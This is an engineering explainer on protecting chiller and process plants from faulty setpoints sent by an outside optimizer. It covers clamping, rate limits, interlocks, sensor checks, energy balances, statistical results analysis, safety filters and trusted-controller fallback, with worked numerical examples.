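In an example with invented values, the water temperature falls from 48°F when it is 60°F outside to 42°F when it is 90°F outside, with a ceiling of 50°F.

| Outdoor temperature | Straight line | Held between 42 and 48°F | With 3°F tolerance | Final upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55°F | 49°F | 48°F | 51°F | 50°F |
| 75°F | 45°F | 45°F | 48°F | 48°F |
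| 95°F | 41°F | 42°F | 45°F | 45°F |

The formula is easy to get wrong. If someone swaps 42 and 48, the inner part gives 48°F and the final limit is 50°F in all weather. The software reports no error, and the plant loses its protection on the days when it needs it. Testing the formula at a few outdoor temperatures, as in the table, would reveal the mistake.

In the trials, this bound applied to a measured temperature, but a local control system could also use the expression as the upper range limit on the setpoint. The limit could then move past the setpoint already in use. For example, the setpoint might be 50°F when the limit drops to 45°F. Rockwell's loop clamps before it ramps, so at 0.5°F per five minutes the setpoint would stay above the limit for 50 minutes. If the loop clamped last, the setpoint would drop 5°F at once. The gradual change is usually better for a comfort limit, because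 weather rarely changes that fast and a failed outdoor sensor is a more likely cause of the sudden drop. A limit that protects equipment should take effect immediately.

Calculated limits can also cross, so that the lower limit is above the upper one. With a lower limit of 46°F and an upper limit of 45°F, the clamping formula returns 45°F for every request. Rockwell's loop treats crossed limits as a fault.

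Limits can also move with the setpoint. *Operator entered SP errors*, a discussion on a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, describes how one plant uses such limits to catch operators' misplaced decimal points. The plant's code sets the limits to the current setpoint plus or minus a tolerance, but keeps them within a wider fixed range. With a setpoint of 44°F, a tolerance of 1°F and a fixed range of 42 to 50°F, the limits are 43 and 45°F.

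A tolerance around the current setpoint works well against a single typing error but less well against an optimizer, because the limits move with every accepted change. If the block clamps each request, six messages asking for 50°F would move the setpoint from 44 to 50°F, and they could all arrive within a minute. Limiting the change per hour requires a rule that tracks time, because the tolerance only limits the change per message.

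### Minimum run times

Neither formula suits equipment that is either on or off. If the optimizer's output goes from two chillers to one and back to two, each value is within the range of zero to three and differs from the last by only one, but the repeated starts could wear out a chiller. In the DeepMind and Trane trials, the two-hour rule on switching chillers, which spans 24 of the optimizer's cycles, prevents such frequent starts.

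A local system can enforce such a rule with a timer for each machine. When a chiller starts, the timer blocks any request to stop it for two hours, and a similar timer can block an early restart. A blocked stop wastes power when the chiller isn't needed, and a blocked restart leaves the building warm when it is. For example, if a chiller stops at 2:00 and the cooling load rises at 2:30, a strict two-hour rule would keep it off until 4:00. Timing each chiller separately reduces this problem, because another idle chiller can start instead if its timer has run out.

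The timer also makes a mistaken stop worse. It only prevents frequent switching and doesn't check whether the remaining chillers can carry the load until the restart. Some decisions have much longer intervals between changes. The order in which the chillers start could change only every few weeks, and Luo and colleagues did not let the optimizer control it.

### Limits that are too tight or too loose

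Limits that are too tight waste energy. Chiller efficiency changes by about 2% per degree, according to PNNL's training slides, so an upper limit of 46°F where 48°F would be safe gives up about 4%, before counting any extra pumping. Luo and colleagues found several cases in which the new limits kept the optimizer from using settings that the plant's old rules had chosen and that it would have used too. They also found temperature limits so tight that both the optimizer and the old rules violated them. Limits that each look reasonable can still be too tight together. In some cycles, no combination of settings satisfied them all, so the optimizer had nothing to send.

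If a rate limit is too tight, the plant adjusts too slowly to changes in the weather and the optimizer's predictions become less reliable. With the limit in the running example, a request for 47°F would move the setpoint only to 45.5°F within the 15 minutes covered by the trials' model, so the model would be predicting the effect of a setpoint that the plant had not yet reached.

Limits that are too loose have no effect until something goes wrong, so people have little reason to review them. One way to find them is to ask an operator what would happen if the plant ran at each limit for a whole day in July. If the operator would expect calls about problems, the limit is probably too loose.

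### Responses to a value outside the limits

Clamping is one of several ways a plant can handle a bad value. The table compares five responses to a request for 52°F when the current setpoint is 44°F and the upper limit is 50°F.

| Response | What the plant does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | Moves toward 50°F | Turns an obvious error into a plausible setpoint |
| Refuse the value | Keeps 44°F and applies the other values in the request | Can leave a mismatched set |
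| Refuse the whole set | Keeps all the previous setpoints | Discards sound values along with the bad one |
| Hold | Keeps all the previous setpoints and ignores new requests until a reset | Old setpoints suit the weather less and less |
| Return to fallback control | Lets the plant's own rules choose | Gives up the savings and disturbs the plant |

The size of a breach is a clue to its cause. A request for 50.2°F may come from rounding or from a small difference between two lists of limits, and clamping it to 50°F does no harm. A request for 7°F is almost certainly 7°C (44.6°F) sent with the wrong unit. Clamping it would give 42°F, which wastes power and looks normal on the operator's screen. Refusing it keeps the setpoint at 44°F and leaves a visible error. A sensible rule is to clamp small breaches of a single, independent value and refuse large ones.

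A plant can likewise either refuse a change that is too fast or make it gradually. If the optimizer is stuck at 50°F, a plant that refuses every jump of more than 0.5°F would never follow it, which is better than gradually reaching 50°F over an hour. But the plant would also refuse a sound request for 47°F, unless the optimizer knew the limit and asked for the change in steps.

Holding the last setpoints is reasonable for a few cycles. Rockwell's loop does this by default when its setpoint fails, but it can switch to a preset value or to the current measurement instead. Neither a held setpoint nor the preset passes through the clamp, so an engineer has to check the preset separately. The preset starts at zero, which the software accepts as valid if the loop's scale runs from 0 to 100°F.

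After several refused setpoints in a row, or one serious breach, the plant should return to fallback control. In the trials, a similar rule ended the optimizer's control when it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. The plant needs time to settle after each change of control, so Luo and colleagues left the first two hours after every handover out of their comparison. A plant that switched back and forth every half hour would never settle, so it makes sense to require a waiting period or an operator's approval before the optimizer takes over again.

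Rate limits need an exception for protective changes. Rockwell's loop can skip the limits during interlocks, maintenance and overrides, so that these changes take effect immediately.

### Clamping one value in a set

An optimizer chooses its setpoints to work together, and changing one of them can spoil the rest. Suppose the building needs 700 tons of cooling. The plant supplies water at 44°F, the water returns at 54°F, and 1,680 gallons flow per minute. The cooling in tons is the flow times the temperature difference, divided by 24:

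1,680 × 10 ÷ 24 = 700 tons

To save pumping power, the optimizer lowers the water temperature setpoint to 40°F and the pump pressure setpoint to a value that gives 1,200 gallons per minute. This also makes 700 tons, because 1,200 × 14 ÷ 24 = 700. But the plant clamps the temperature at its lower limit of 42°F and accepts the new pump pressure, which leaves 1,200 × 12 ÷ 24 = 600 tons, or 100 tons too little.

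The rate limit makes the first few minutes worse. The flow drops within about five minutes, but by then the water has cooled only to 43.5°F. If it still returns at 54°F, the plant delivers 525 tons, a quarter less than the building needs. In a real building, warmer return water would offset some of the loss, but the rooms would warm up too. Every value is within its limits, although neither the optimizer nor any engineer chose this combination.

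Refusing the whole set avoids the problem, since the plant stays at 44°F and 1,680 gallons per minute. The laboratory gatekeeper in the previous section follows this rule. A less drastic option is to move every value by the same fraction of its requested change. The rate limit allows one eighth of the requested temperature change, 0.5°F out of 4°F, so the plant also makes one eighth of the flow change. That gives 43.5°F and 1,620 gallons per minute, or about 709 tons. Scaling doesn't work for starting or stopping whole machines, which are either on or off. If a minimum run time blocks a request to stop a chiller, the plant should usually also refuse the settings that the optimizer calculated for fewer chillers.

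### Reporting the applied value

The optimizer needs a record of the setpoint the plant actually used. Suppose it requests 47°F and predicts that the chiller will use 6% less power, at 2% per degree. In the first five minutes, the setpoint rises from 44 to 44.5°F, and the saving averages about 0.5%. If the optimizer records this as the result of 47°F, it will wrongly learn that warmer water saves almost no power. If it learns from new data every day, as the one in the trials did, the error will soon affect its choices.

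An optimizer with the wrong value for the current setpoint can also make the wrong next request. The optimizer in the trials mostly evaluated small changes from its previous action. If such an optimizer has the setpoint recorded as 47°F when it is really 44.5°F, it may request 46.5°F to make the water slightly colder, and the plant will make it warmer instead.

Controllers already have ways to return this information. Fieldbus blocks output a starting value for the outside application to use when it sets up remote control, and Rockwell's documentation specifies that an outer controller should start from Val_SP, the setpoint after clamping and ramping. Rockwell Automation's *PPID ramp and operator ramp values* explains that if an operator asks for 47°F in ten minutes, the operator's ramp screen shows the target after clamping and a new ramp time that respects the rate limit, which would be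 thirty minutes in the running example.

After every request, an optimizer should receive the value it requested, the target after clamping, the setpoint now in use and the reason for any difference. The reason matters because the local software can change. During the trials, engineers repeatedly revised the program that turned the optimizer's actions into equipment commands, so the same request could have had a different effect from one month to the next.

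These replies would also help an attacker who controls the optimizer work out the plant's limits. This matters little if the plant already sends its setpoints off site with its other readings, since the attacker could find the limits by watching where the setpoints stop.

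## Checking a setpoint against the state of the plant

A range limit accepts a condenser-water flow setpoint of 2,000 gallons per minute whether the pump is running or disassembled for repair. To reject the setpoint when the pump is disassembled, the local control system has to compare it with the state of the plant, which includes current measurements, equipment status and operating mode. This check depends on accurate sensors, so a plant that relies on it has to test them too.

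### Preconditions and interlocks

A precondition must be true before the plant carries out a request. An interlock keeps testing its condition afterwards, and stops or overrides the equipment if the condition fails. A plant needs both, because a pump can meet the precondition at 2:00 and break down at 2:01.

Preconditions often form chains. A chiller may start only if water is flowing through both its evaporator and its condenser. Each flow needs a running pump, and each pump needs an open valve. If the optimizer requests another chiller while that chiller's pumps are off, the local system can open the valves, start the pumps, wait for flow, and then start the chiller. It can't do this if a technician has locked out one of the pumps for repair. Whoever writes the list of preconditions should therefore mark which ones the software may bring about and which ones only a person may change.

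The check also depends on how the plant establishes that a condition is true. A "run" command shows only that the software tried to start the pump. If the coupling between motor and pump has broken, the motor can turn without moving any water, so a flow meter reading is better evidence. Maintenance status is weaker evidence because it usually depends on someone remembering to enter it.

A range limit can also depend on equipment status. The trial site that allowed up to 5,400 gallons per minute of condenser water had up to three pumps to supply it. If the pumps are identical, each supplies roughly 1,800, so the plant can reach only about 3,600 with one under repair. A request for 4,500 would still pass the fixed range check, and the two remaining pumps would run at full capacity and fall about 900 short. A limit of 1,800 times the number of available pumps would reject that request.

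The operating mode determines which setpoints have any effect. In cold weather, some plants switch to free cooling, which cools the water without running the chillers' compressors. Luo and colleagues used one optimizer that always sent values for both modes, and the plant ignored those that did not apply. This keeps the message format simple but can cause problems when the mode changes. For example, a message sent while the chillers are running normally might include a free-cooling temperature of 52°F. The value has no effect in that mode, so it may be poorly optimized. If an operator then switches the plant to free cooling and the local system takes the temperature from the last message, the plant will start using 52°F as its setpoint. It is safer to use the plant's own value until a request arrives that the optimizer calculated for the new mode.

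### Rockwell's design for checking cloud commands

*Secure Command Execution from a Cloud Monitoring System* (Asenjo and Maturana, 2018), a Rockwell Automation patent application filed in 2016 (US 2018/0083982), describes an early design that includes a check on operating conditions. A program at the plant, called a cloud agent, sits between the cloud service and the equipment. It holds an encrypted file, the execution manifest, that describes each device and the conditions for sending it a command.

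When a command arrives, the agent decrypts the manifest and can check that it lists the named device, that the command meets a criterion for the device's operating condition, and that the value is within the device's limits. The agent opens a secure link to the device only after it approves the command, and it alerts the cloud service when it refuses one. It also times each approved command and sends an alert if the command takes too long. The alert would reveal a valve that accepted a new position and then stuck halfway, which no earlier check could detect.

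The design leaves the hardest part, working out the rules about operating conditions, to the user. It provides a place for these rules but doesn't supply any, such as which flows a chiller needs before it starts. It also allows part of the manifest to come from data that the cloud service generated earlier, so a fault in the service could loosen the conditions that are supposed to catch it. The application shows that engineers at a large supplier had worked out the idea by 2016, but it reports no tests, and patent applicants tend to claim as much as they can, so it isn't evidence of how well the design performs.

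### Comparing the optimizer's snapshot with current readings

The optimizer calculates a setpoint from a snapshot, the set of readings that the plant sent it. By the time the requested setpoint arrives, the plant may have changed. The local system can keep a copy of every snapshot and, before applying a setpoint, compare the snapshot used to calculate it with current readings. Machine status and operating mode should match exactly, while measurements may differ within a tolerance.

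| Reading | Snapshot | Now | Allowed difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Chillers | Chillers | None | Pass |
| Chillers running | 2 | 2 | None | Pass |
| Condenser pumps running | 2 | 1 | None | Fail |
| Cooling load | 500 tons | 520 tons | 50 tons | Pass |
| Outdoor temperature | 84°F | 83°F | 3°F | Pass |

The local system should refuse the whole set of setpoints here, because the optimizer chose them for a plant with two condenser pumps.

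Setting the tolerances takes judgment. Engineers can look up how much each reading normally changes between snapshot and request, and set the tolerance just above nearly all of those changes. This keeps false rejections rare but doesn't establish whether a change matters. A 50-ton rise in load may be harmless at midday but may require another chiller when the running ones are near capacity.

A setpoint request can identify the snapshot it was computed from by number, or it can return the readings themselves. If it gives a number, the plant compares its own copy of the snapshot with current data, which detects only changes in the plant. Returning the readings also lets the plant detect data that changed on the way to the optimizer. In the DeepMind and Trane trials, the software could fill a short gap with an earlier reading if one was missing from the current five-minute window, so a recent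 snapshot could still contain an old value for the load. Asenjo and Maturana's agent can also filter data before it leaves the site. Their example removes pressure readings above a set value, so the optimizer would not receive the readings most likely to indicate trouble.

A stuck thermometer passes this comparison every time, because it gives the same reading in the snapshot and now.

### Mass and energy balances

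Setpoints that are each within range can together supply too little cooling. An energy balance tests for this with the formula from the previous section, which calculates tons of cooling as flow in gallons per minute times temperature difference in °F, divided by 24. The 24 comes from the units. A gallon of water weighs about 8.34 pounds, and a British thermal unit (BTU) is the heat that changes the temperature of one pound of water by 1°F. A flow of one gallon per minute, cooled by 1°F, gives up 8.34 × 60, or about 500 BTU per hour. A ton of cooling is 12,000 BTU per hour, and 12,000 ÷ 500 = 24. Water with antifreeze requires a different divisor.

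Suppose the building needs 500 tons, water returns from it at 54°F, and the optimizer requests 1,200 gallons per minute at 46°F. The difference is 8°F:

1,200 × 8 ÷ 24 = 400 tons

The requested setpoints would provide only 400 of the 500 tons of cooling needed, even though 46°F is well inside the permitted range of 40 to 52°F and the flow may also be normal. Either 1,500 gallons per minute at 46°F or 1,200 at 44°F would provide the full 500 tons.

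The check must allow for measurement error. If each thermometer can be off by half a degree, the true difference lies between 7 and 9°F and the true cooling between 350 and 450 tons. Errors of this size can't explain a shortfall of 100 tons, but they could explain one of 30 tons. A larger error could hide the shortfall. If the return thermometer reads 56°F when the water is at 54°F, the difference looks like 10°F and the request appears to supply exactly 500 tons.

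The plant can cancel some of this error by calculating its present load with the same instruments. Suppose it is running at 1,500 gallons per minute and 46°F. The load calculated with the faulty thermometer is 625 tons, so the requested 500 tons is still a fifth too little.

Some optimizers set flow indirectly. The one in the trials set the pressure difference that the chilled-water pumps maintain, between 12.5 and 20 pounds per square inch. If the valves in the building stay where they are, flow changes roughly with the square root of the pressure difference, so a drop from 20 to 12.5 cuts the flow by about 21%. But the valves open as the rooms warm up, which restores some of the flow. An energy balance on such a setpoint is therefore an estimate, and the plant should reject the setpoint only if the estimated shortfall is large.

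Mass balances work the same way for chemicals. Suppose a waterworks adds chlorine solution with 100 grams of chlorine per litre, and the optimizer sets the dosing pump to 12 litres per hour. The pump then adds 1,200 grams of chlorine per hour, which gives a dose of 2 milligrams per litre in a water flow of 600 cubic metres per hour. If the flow has since fallen to 200 cubic metres per hour, the same pump setting gives 6 milligrams per litre. A check that divides the chlorine added per hour by the current water flow catches this change, which a range limit on the pump would miss.

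### Testing the measurements

All of these checks can go wrong if a reading is wrong. The simplest tests look at one sensor at a time.

- A missing reading is easy to detect. The difficulty is deciding how long the plant may keep using the previous one.
- A stuck sensor returns exactly the same number again and again, while a working one nearly always shows a little noise. But a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees can also show 44°F for an hour in a well-controlled plant.
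- A jump is a change faster than the process allows. Several thousand gallons of water cannot warm by 10°F in ten seconds.
- An implausible reading breaks a physical rule, such as plain water still flowing at 25°F.

Luo and colleagues encountered all four faults at their first site. They could recalculate some of the bad values or infer them from other measurements, and they dropped the rest from the training data. They also turned the faults into a checklist, which made the work at the second site much quicker. During live control, a plant can't skip a period with bad readings, so it has to find a substitute for each bad reading or stop using recommendations that depend on it.

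A sensor that drifts slowly passes every test on the list, so detecting the drift requires a second measurement of the same quantity. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, the plant can use the middle value. If they read 44.1, 44.3 and 47.0°F, it uses 44.3°F and flags the thermometer reading 47.0°F for repair. This method fails if a technician calibrated all three against the same faulty reference.

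Readings from meters on connected pipes can also be compared. Suppose two chillers feed one main pipe, and their meters read 610 and 600 gallons per minute while the meter on the main pipe reads 1,150. Without a leak, the main flow should equal the sum of the chiller flows, but that sum is 1,210, which is 60 more than the main reading. Data reconciliation adjusts all the readings until they balance, and changes the least reliable ones most. If the meters' typical errors (standard deviations) are 10, 10 and 20 gallons per minute, the method divides the 60 in proportion to their squares, which are 100, 100 and 400. Each chiller reading falls by 10 and the main reading rises by 40, which gives 600 + 590 = 1,190.

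Reconciliation assumes that every meter is basically sound. Gross-error detection tests that assumption by comparing the imbalance with the amount that ordinary errors would produce:

60 ÷ √(100 + 100 + 400) = 2.4

Ordinary errors would cause an imbalance this large less than 2% of the time, so the meters are worth checking. An imbalance of 150 would give 6.1, which almost certainly means a broken meter or a leak. The plant has to run this test before it reconciles anything, because reconciliation would spread a broken meter's error over the good ones and make all three values wrong.

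A single balance can't show which meter is wrong, but a second one that shares some of the same instruments often can. A chiller's condenser water carries away the heat from the building plus nearly all the power drawn by the compressor. If a chiller absorbs 500 tons and its compressor draws 300 kilowatts, equivalent to about 85 tons, the condenser water should carry about 585 tons. If the readings put it at 480 tons, at least one of them is wrong, because a chiller cannot reject less heat than it absorbs.

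Both methods need a fairly steady plant. For a few minutes after a pump starts, the flows and temperatures are out of balance even when every sensor is accurate.

### The 45°F limit and the 47°F setpoint

Disagreement between sensors can cause a check to refuse a sound setpoint. In the example from the first section, the chillers' setpoint was 47°F because their own thermometers read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The site allowed chiller setpoints up to 52°F, but if an engineer had copied the supply pipe's 45°F limit to the chillers, the check would have refused the request.

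A better check adjusts the bound by the measured offset between the thermometers. When only one chiller is running, its outlet and the main pipe should be at about the same temperature, so Luo and colleagues used those periods to find the drift between the thermometers. The local system could do the same and set the bound to 45°F plus the recent difference between the readings. If the difference is 2°F, the bound is 47°F and the request for 47°F passes. If a technician recalibrates the chillers' thermometers and the difference falls to zero, the bound returns to 45°F and the local system rejects that request.

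The optimizer may adapt more slowly, because its daily retraining used all the data collected so far and one day of new readings is a small part of that. The local bound could catch the optimizer's mistakes until it adapts. The correction to the bound needs a limit of perhaps 3°F, or a failed thermometer could move the bound to any value.

Luo and colleagues call the 2°F difference a miscalibration but do not identify which thermometer was off, and whether 47°F was safe depends on which one it was. If the chillers' thermometers read high, the water in the main pipe was at 45°F. If the main pipe's thermometer read low, the water was at 47°F, over the limit the building's managers had intended, even though every reading looked correct.

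An energy balance could show which thermometer is right. If one chiller is set to 45°F, the water returns at 53°F, and the flow is 1,200 gallons per minute, the temperature difference is 8°F by the chiller's thermometer, which corresponds to 400 tons of cooling. The difference is 10°F by the main thermometer, which corresponds to 500 tons. The heat in the condenser water, minus the compressor's power, should come close to one of these figures. Ordinary instruments can distinguish between them.

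### When the check uses the same faulty sensor

If the main supply thermometer reads 2°F low, the optimizer sends 47°F because the reading in the main pipe will then be 45°F. The local check uses the same thermometer, calculates the same 45°F and accepts the request. The adjusted bound also accepts it because it relies on the same faulty reading. Of these checks, only a fixed bound of 45°F would stop the warm water, though that bound would be a nuisance if the chiller thermometer were the faulty one.

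A thermometer shared by an optimizer and its check can cause what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats two protections at once. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the results of their own actions, warns that shared data can create such failures and that an evaluation is worth less if the evaluator depends on the system it evaluates. The survey mostly covers robots and vehicles, but the shared thermometer fits its description.

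A local check is more independent of the optimizer if it uses measurements that the optimizer doesn't. The optimizer in the trials left out 126 of the site's measurements. Many of those are probably irrelevant or closely related to the ones it used, but some could reveal warm water without a thermometer in the supply pipe. If most of the cooling valves in the building are wide open and the air is getting humid, the water is too warm even if the main thermometer reads 45°F. This evidence arrives perhaps half an hour after the setpoint changes, so it is more useful for ending a run of bad setpoints than for stopping the first one.

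### Is the change larger than the noise?

An optimizer that receives noisy readings produces noisy setpoints. With a constant load, it might output 46.0°F, then 46.4, then 45.9. None of these is dangerous, but each change moves valves and compressors for no gain. Refineries and chemical plants encountered this problem decades ago in real-time optimization, which uses a model of the process to recalculate the most profitable setpoints. Miletic and Marlin's *Results analysis for real-time optimization (RTO)* warns that such a system might change conditions too often in response to measurement noise.

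Miletic and Marlin (1998), in *On-line Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization*, put a statistical test called results analysis between the optimizer and the controllers, so that only statistically significant changes were applied. In their case studies, the test rejected most changes caused by noise and let most meaningful ones through, and profit rose with fewer changes to the plant.

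Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, give the arithmetic for a similar test. The plant first collects a set of readings, 50 in their example, and measures their scatter. It then works out how much of that scatter reaches the setpoint. If the measured load varies by about 10 tons and the optimizer moves the water temperature by 0.03°F for each ton, noise alone moves the setpoint by about 0.3°F. For one setpoint, the test statistic is

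T² = (new setpoint − current setpoint)² ÷ (scatter of the setpoint)²

A change from 46.0 to 46.4°F gives (0.4 ÷ 0.3)², or 1.8, and a change from 46.0 to 47.0°F gives 11.1. With 50 readings and a 99% confidence level, the limit for one setpoint is about 7.3, so the plant applies the change to 47.0°F but not the change to 46.4°F.

For several setpoints, a matrix Q replaces the squared scatter. Q records how much noise moves each setpoint and how far they move together:

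T² = (new − current)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (new − current)

The limit depends on the number of setpoints m, the number of readings N, and a value F from a standard statistical table:

limit = F × m(N + 1)(N − 1) ÷ (N(N − m))

For two setpoints and 50 readings, F is 5.06 and Cheng and Zafiriou's limit is 10.53. Testing the setpoints together can reveal a change that separate tests would miss. If noise moves the two independently and each has changed by 2.5 times its scatter, each has a T² of 6.25, below the single-setpoint limit of 7.3. Their combined T² is 12.5, above the limit of 10.53, so the plant applies both setpoints.

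Cheng and Zafiriou tried the test on a simulated reactor, with an optimizer that adjusted one feed flow and the temperature. They gave the optimizer's model the wrong reaction rates and added 1.2% noise to the measurements. Without the test, the optimizer came close to the best settings in 22 steps and then kept moving around them. With the test, the plant applied changes during those 22 steps and rejected them afterwards. The test wrongly rejected one useful change, at step 14, but this did not affect the outcome. The continued movement had cost little profit in this reactor, so the main benefit of the test was steadier operation.

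Yip and Marlin (2003), in *Results Analysis in a Constrained Real-Time Optimization (RTO) System*, extended the method to optimizers that work near their limits, where noise can change which limits apply. They calculate a region of uncertainty around the last applied settings and another around the new ones, and enlarge both until they touch. The plant applies the new settings only if the regions have to grow past a chosen confidence level before touching. Otherwise, the old and new settings are too similar to justify a change.

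They simulated 100 optimizer runs on another reactor and made one of its reactions 50% faster at run 50.

| Confidence level required for a change | Total profit |
|---|---|
| No test | $106,570 |
| 50% | $106,670 |
| 70% | $106,370 |

At 50%, the test removed many unnecessary movements and raised profit by about 0.1%. At 70%, profit was about 0.2% lower than with no test, because the plant responded too slowly to the real change. Yip and Marlin give only one total for each level, so a $100 difference may be partly due to chance. The more useful finding is that an overly strict test can reduce profit.

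Results analysis doesn't protect against faulty sensors. A thermometer that always reads 2°F low has normal scatter, so the setpoints calculated from it pass as meaningful changes. A stuck sensor is worse because its readings have no scatter, so the calculation treats it as perfectly precise, and T² can become enormous or impossible to compute. The plant therefore has to check its sensors before running results analysis. Miletic and Marlin, in *Results diagnosis for real-time process operations optimization*, add a test of the model that blocks new parameter estimates when the data don't contain enough information to determine them.

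### Is the plant steady enough?

The methods in these studies assume that the plant has settled before the optimizer runs again. A local system can check this by comparing averages of recent readings. Suppose the water temperature averaged 44.2°F over six readings and 44.9°F over the next six, with a typical scatter of 0.2°F. Scatter alone would make the averages differ by about 0.12°F. The actual difference of 0.7°F is about six times that, so the temperature is still rising and the optimizer should not run again yet.

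Waiting suits a refinery that recalculates its setpoints every few hours, but it is less suitable for a chiller plant because the load in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside. A strict test could block the optimizer for most of a summer morning, when better setpoints would save the most. A sensible compromise for an optimizer that acts every five minutes is to wait only after large disturbances, such as a chiller starting, and not to delay changes that protect equipment.

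Tests for noise also conflict with how a learning optimizer improves. In the trials, the optimizer deliberately chose a promising setting with an uncertain effect about 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day. A results-analysis test would reject the smaller experiments as noise, and the model would lose some of the data it learns from. The optimizer could label its experiments so that the plant exempts them from this one test. They should still have to pass the preconditions and balances, because an experiment can overload a chiller as easily as any other request.

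## Predicting the effect of a setpoint before releasing it

Some recommendations, such as stopping one of two chillers on a warm afternoon, do harm only after a delay. To catch them, the local control system needs a model of the plant that it can run forward from the current readings. Engineers often call such a model a digital twin.

A plant can use the model in three ways. It can simulate the recommendation and reject it if the result breaks a limit. It can search for the nearest value that breaks no limit, as a safety filter does. Or it can let the optimizer run and switch to a trusted controller while recovery is still possible, which is called the Simplex architecture.

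### Simulate, then accept or refuse

The local system copies the plant's current state into the model, applies the recommended setpoint there, runs the model forward and compares every predicted value with its limit. It releases the setpoint only if every value is within its limit.

Suppose a plant has two 500-ton chillers, and the cooling load is 480 tons at 2:00 and rising by 60 tons an hour. The optimizer sends a command to stop one chiller, which would then have to stay off for two hours. The pipes hold 20,000 gallons of water at 44°F, and the upper limit is 48°F. Warming that much water by 1°F takes 20,000 × 8.34 ÷ 12,000, or 13.9 ton-hours, where a ton-hour is one ton of cooling for an hour. The load passes 500 tons at 2:20, and the remaining chiller can't meet it after that.

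| Time | Load | Accumulated shortfall | Predicted water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:15 | 495 tons | 0 ton-hours | 44.0°F |
| 3:00 | 540 tons | 13 ton-hours | 45.0°F |
| 3:30 | 570 tons | 41 ton-hours | 46.9°F |
| 4:00 | 600 tons | 83 ton-hours | 50.0°F |

The water crosses its limit at about 3:42. A 15-minute prediction would find nothing wrong, and neither would a one-hour prediction. The prediction has to cover at least the two hours for which the decision commits the plant. (The example is simplified. In a real building the rooms would absorb some of the heat, so the water would warm more slowly and the rooms would warm too.)

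The result also depends on the load forecast. If the load rises by 45 tons an hour instead of 60, the water reaches only 47.9°F by 4:00 and the same recommendation passes.

Refusing every action that crosses a limit works badly when the plant is already in trouble, because every available action may cross one. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) lists criteria that suit this case better: how much unsafe exposure the simulation predicts, how soon the plant reaches a safe state, whether it stays there, and whether the action requires more than the equipment can deliver. It also makes sense to simulate a refusal, which leaves the plant on its old setpoints or fallback control. If that leads to 52°F water, a recommendation that leads to 49°F is the better choice.

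### The nearest acceptable value

A safety filter changes a bad recommendation as little as possible. If r is the recommended setpoint and u is the one that the plant will use, the filter solves this problem:

minimize (u − r)²

subject to: every predicted state stays within its limits, and the last predicted state is one from which fallback control can keep the plant within them.

With several setpoints, the filter adds up the squared differences. If the recommendation already meets both conditions, the smallest difference is zero, so the recommendation passes unchanged.

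The condition on the last state keeps the check from approving a setpoint just because the prediction ends before a limit is exceeded. In the chiller example, a prediction that stopped at 3:30 would show water at 46.9°F, within the 48°F limit. But the second chiller cannot restart until 4:00, so by 3:30 neither the optimizer nor fallback control can keep the water below 48°F. With the condition, the check would reject the request even if the prediction covered only 90 minutes.

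The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) meets this condition by always keeping an escape plan. It predicts the state that the requested action would produce, then tries many random sequences of later actions from there. If at least one sequence stays safe and ends in a state that the system can hold safely, the filter allows the request and stores that sequence. Otherwise, it uses the next step of the last stored sequence. In the paper's vehicle simulations, the safe final state is a standstill, so the prediction has to cover the time needed to brake. For the chiller plant, it would have to cover the time needed to get another chiller running.

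Suppose a computer room gives off 100 kilowatts of heat and must not exceed 32°C. The optimizer outputs setpoints of 21°C for the supply air and 8 kilograms per second for its flow. Each kilogram of air takes up about 1 kilojoule per degree, so the air warms by 100 ÷ 8, or 12.5°C, and the room settles at 33.5°C. A filter could meet the limit by lowering the supply temperature by 1.5°C or by raising the flow by 1.1 kilograms per second. The nearest setpoints that meet the limit, those with the smallest combined change, are about 20.5°C and 8.7 kilograms per second.

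That answer treats one degree and one kilogram per second as changes of equal size. If the engineers had entered the flow in tonnes per hour, the same change in flow would count 3.6 times as much, and the filter would change the temperature more and the flow less. The engineers therefore have to choose a weight for each setpoint. The nearest setting may not be the cheapest, because the formula doesn't include the cost of fan power.

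### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, written h, gives each state of the plant a safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A filter built on one limits how much of the margin the plant may use up in each step:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) × h(current state)

The number s lies between 0 and 1. If the water limit is 48°F, a first attempt at h is 48 minus the water temperature, which gives a margin of 4 at 44°F. If s is 0.25, at least three quarters of the margin must remain after each five-minute step, so the water may warm to 45°F, then 45.75°F, then 46.3°F. The permitted rise shrinks as the water approaches its limit. If s is 1, the water may reach 48°F in one step, and the filter intervenes only to stop it from going higher.

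This simple h is not a valid barrier function for the chiller plant. The definition requires that, from every safe state, some available action satisfies the inequality. At 3:30 in the example, the margin is about 1.1, so the water must be no warmer than 47.2°F five minutes later, but it will be at 47.4°F and the only chiller that could help is locked out. A better h would be 48 minus the highest temperature the water would reach if fallback control took over now. That margin turns negative as soon as the chiller stops at 2:00, so the filter would refuse the stop.

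A valid h is hard to find when many limits interact. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch start from a set of states that engineers have already calculated to be safe, meaning that from each state some action keeps the system inside the set. They then measure how far the set would have to shrink or grow for its edge to pass through the current state. If the safe range is 40 to 48°F with its centre at 44°F, a temperature of 47°F is three quarters of the way to the edge, so h is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The same method works for sets with many dimensions. If the set also has enough margin for disturbances, the filter steers the system back inside after it has left.

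The filter ran on a real electric motor drive, which needs a new decision every 150 microseconds, and the slowest calculation took 28 microseconds. The method applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. It would fit a chiller plant less well, because the plant's machines start and stop and the cooling depends on flow multiplied by temperature difference.

### Switching to a trusted controller

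In the Simplex architecture, the optimizer controls the plant as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still rescue it. A monitor checks this every cycle and switches to the trusted controller when one more cycle might put the plant beyond rescue. The monitor switches back to the optimizer after the plant has recovered. In the chiller plant, the fallback rules could serve as the trusted controller if someone has worked out which conditions they can recover the plant from.

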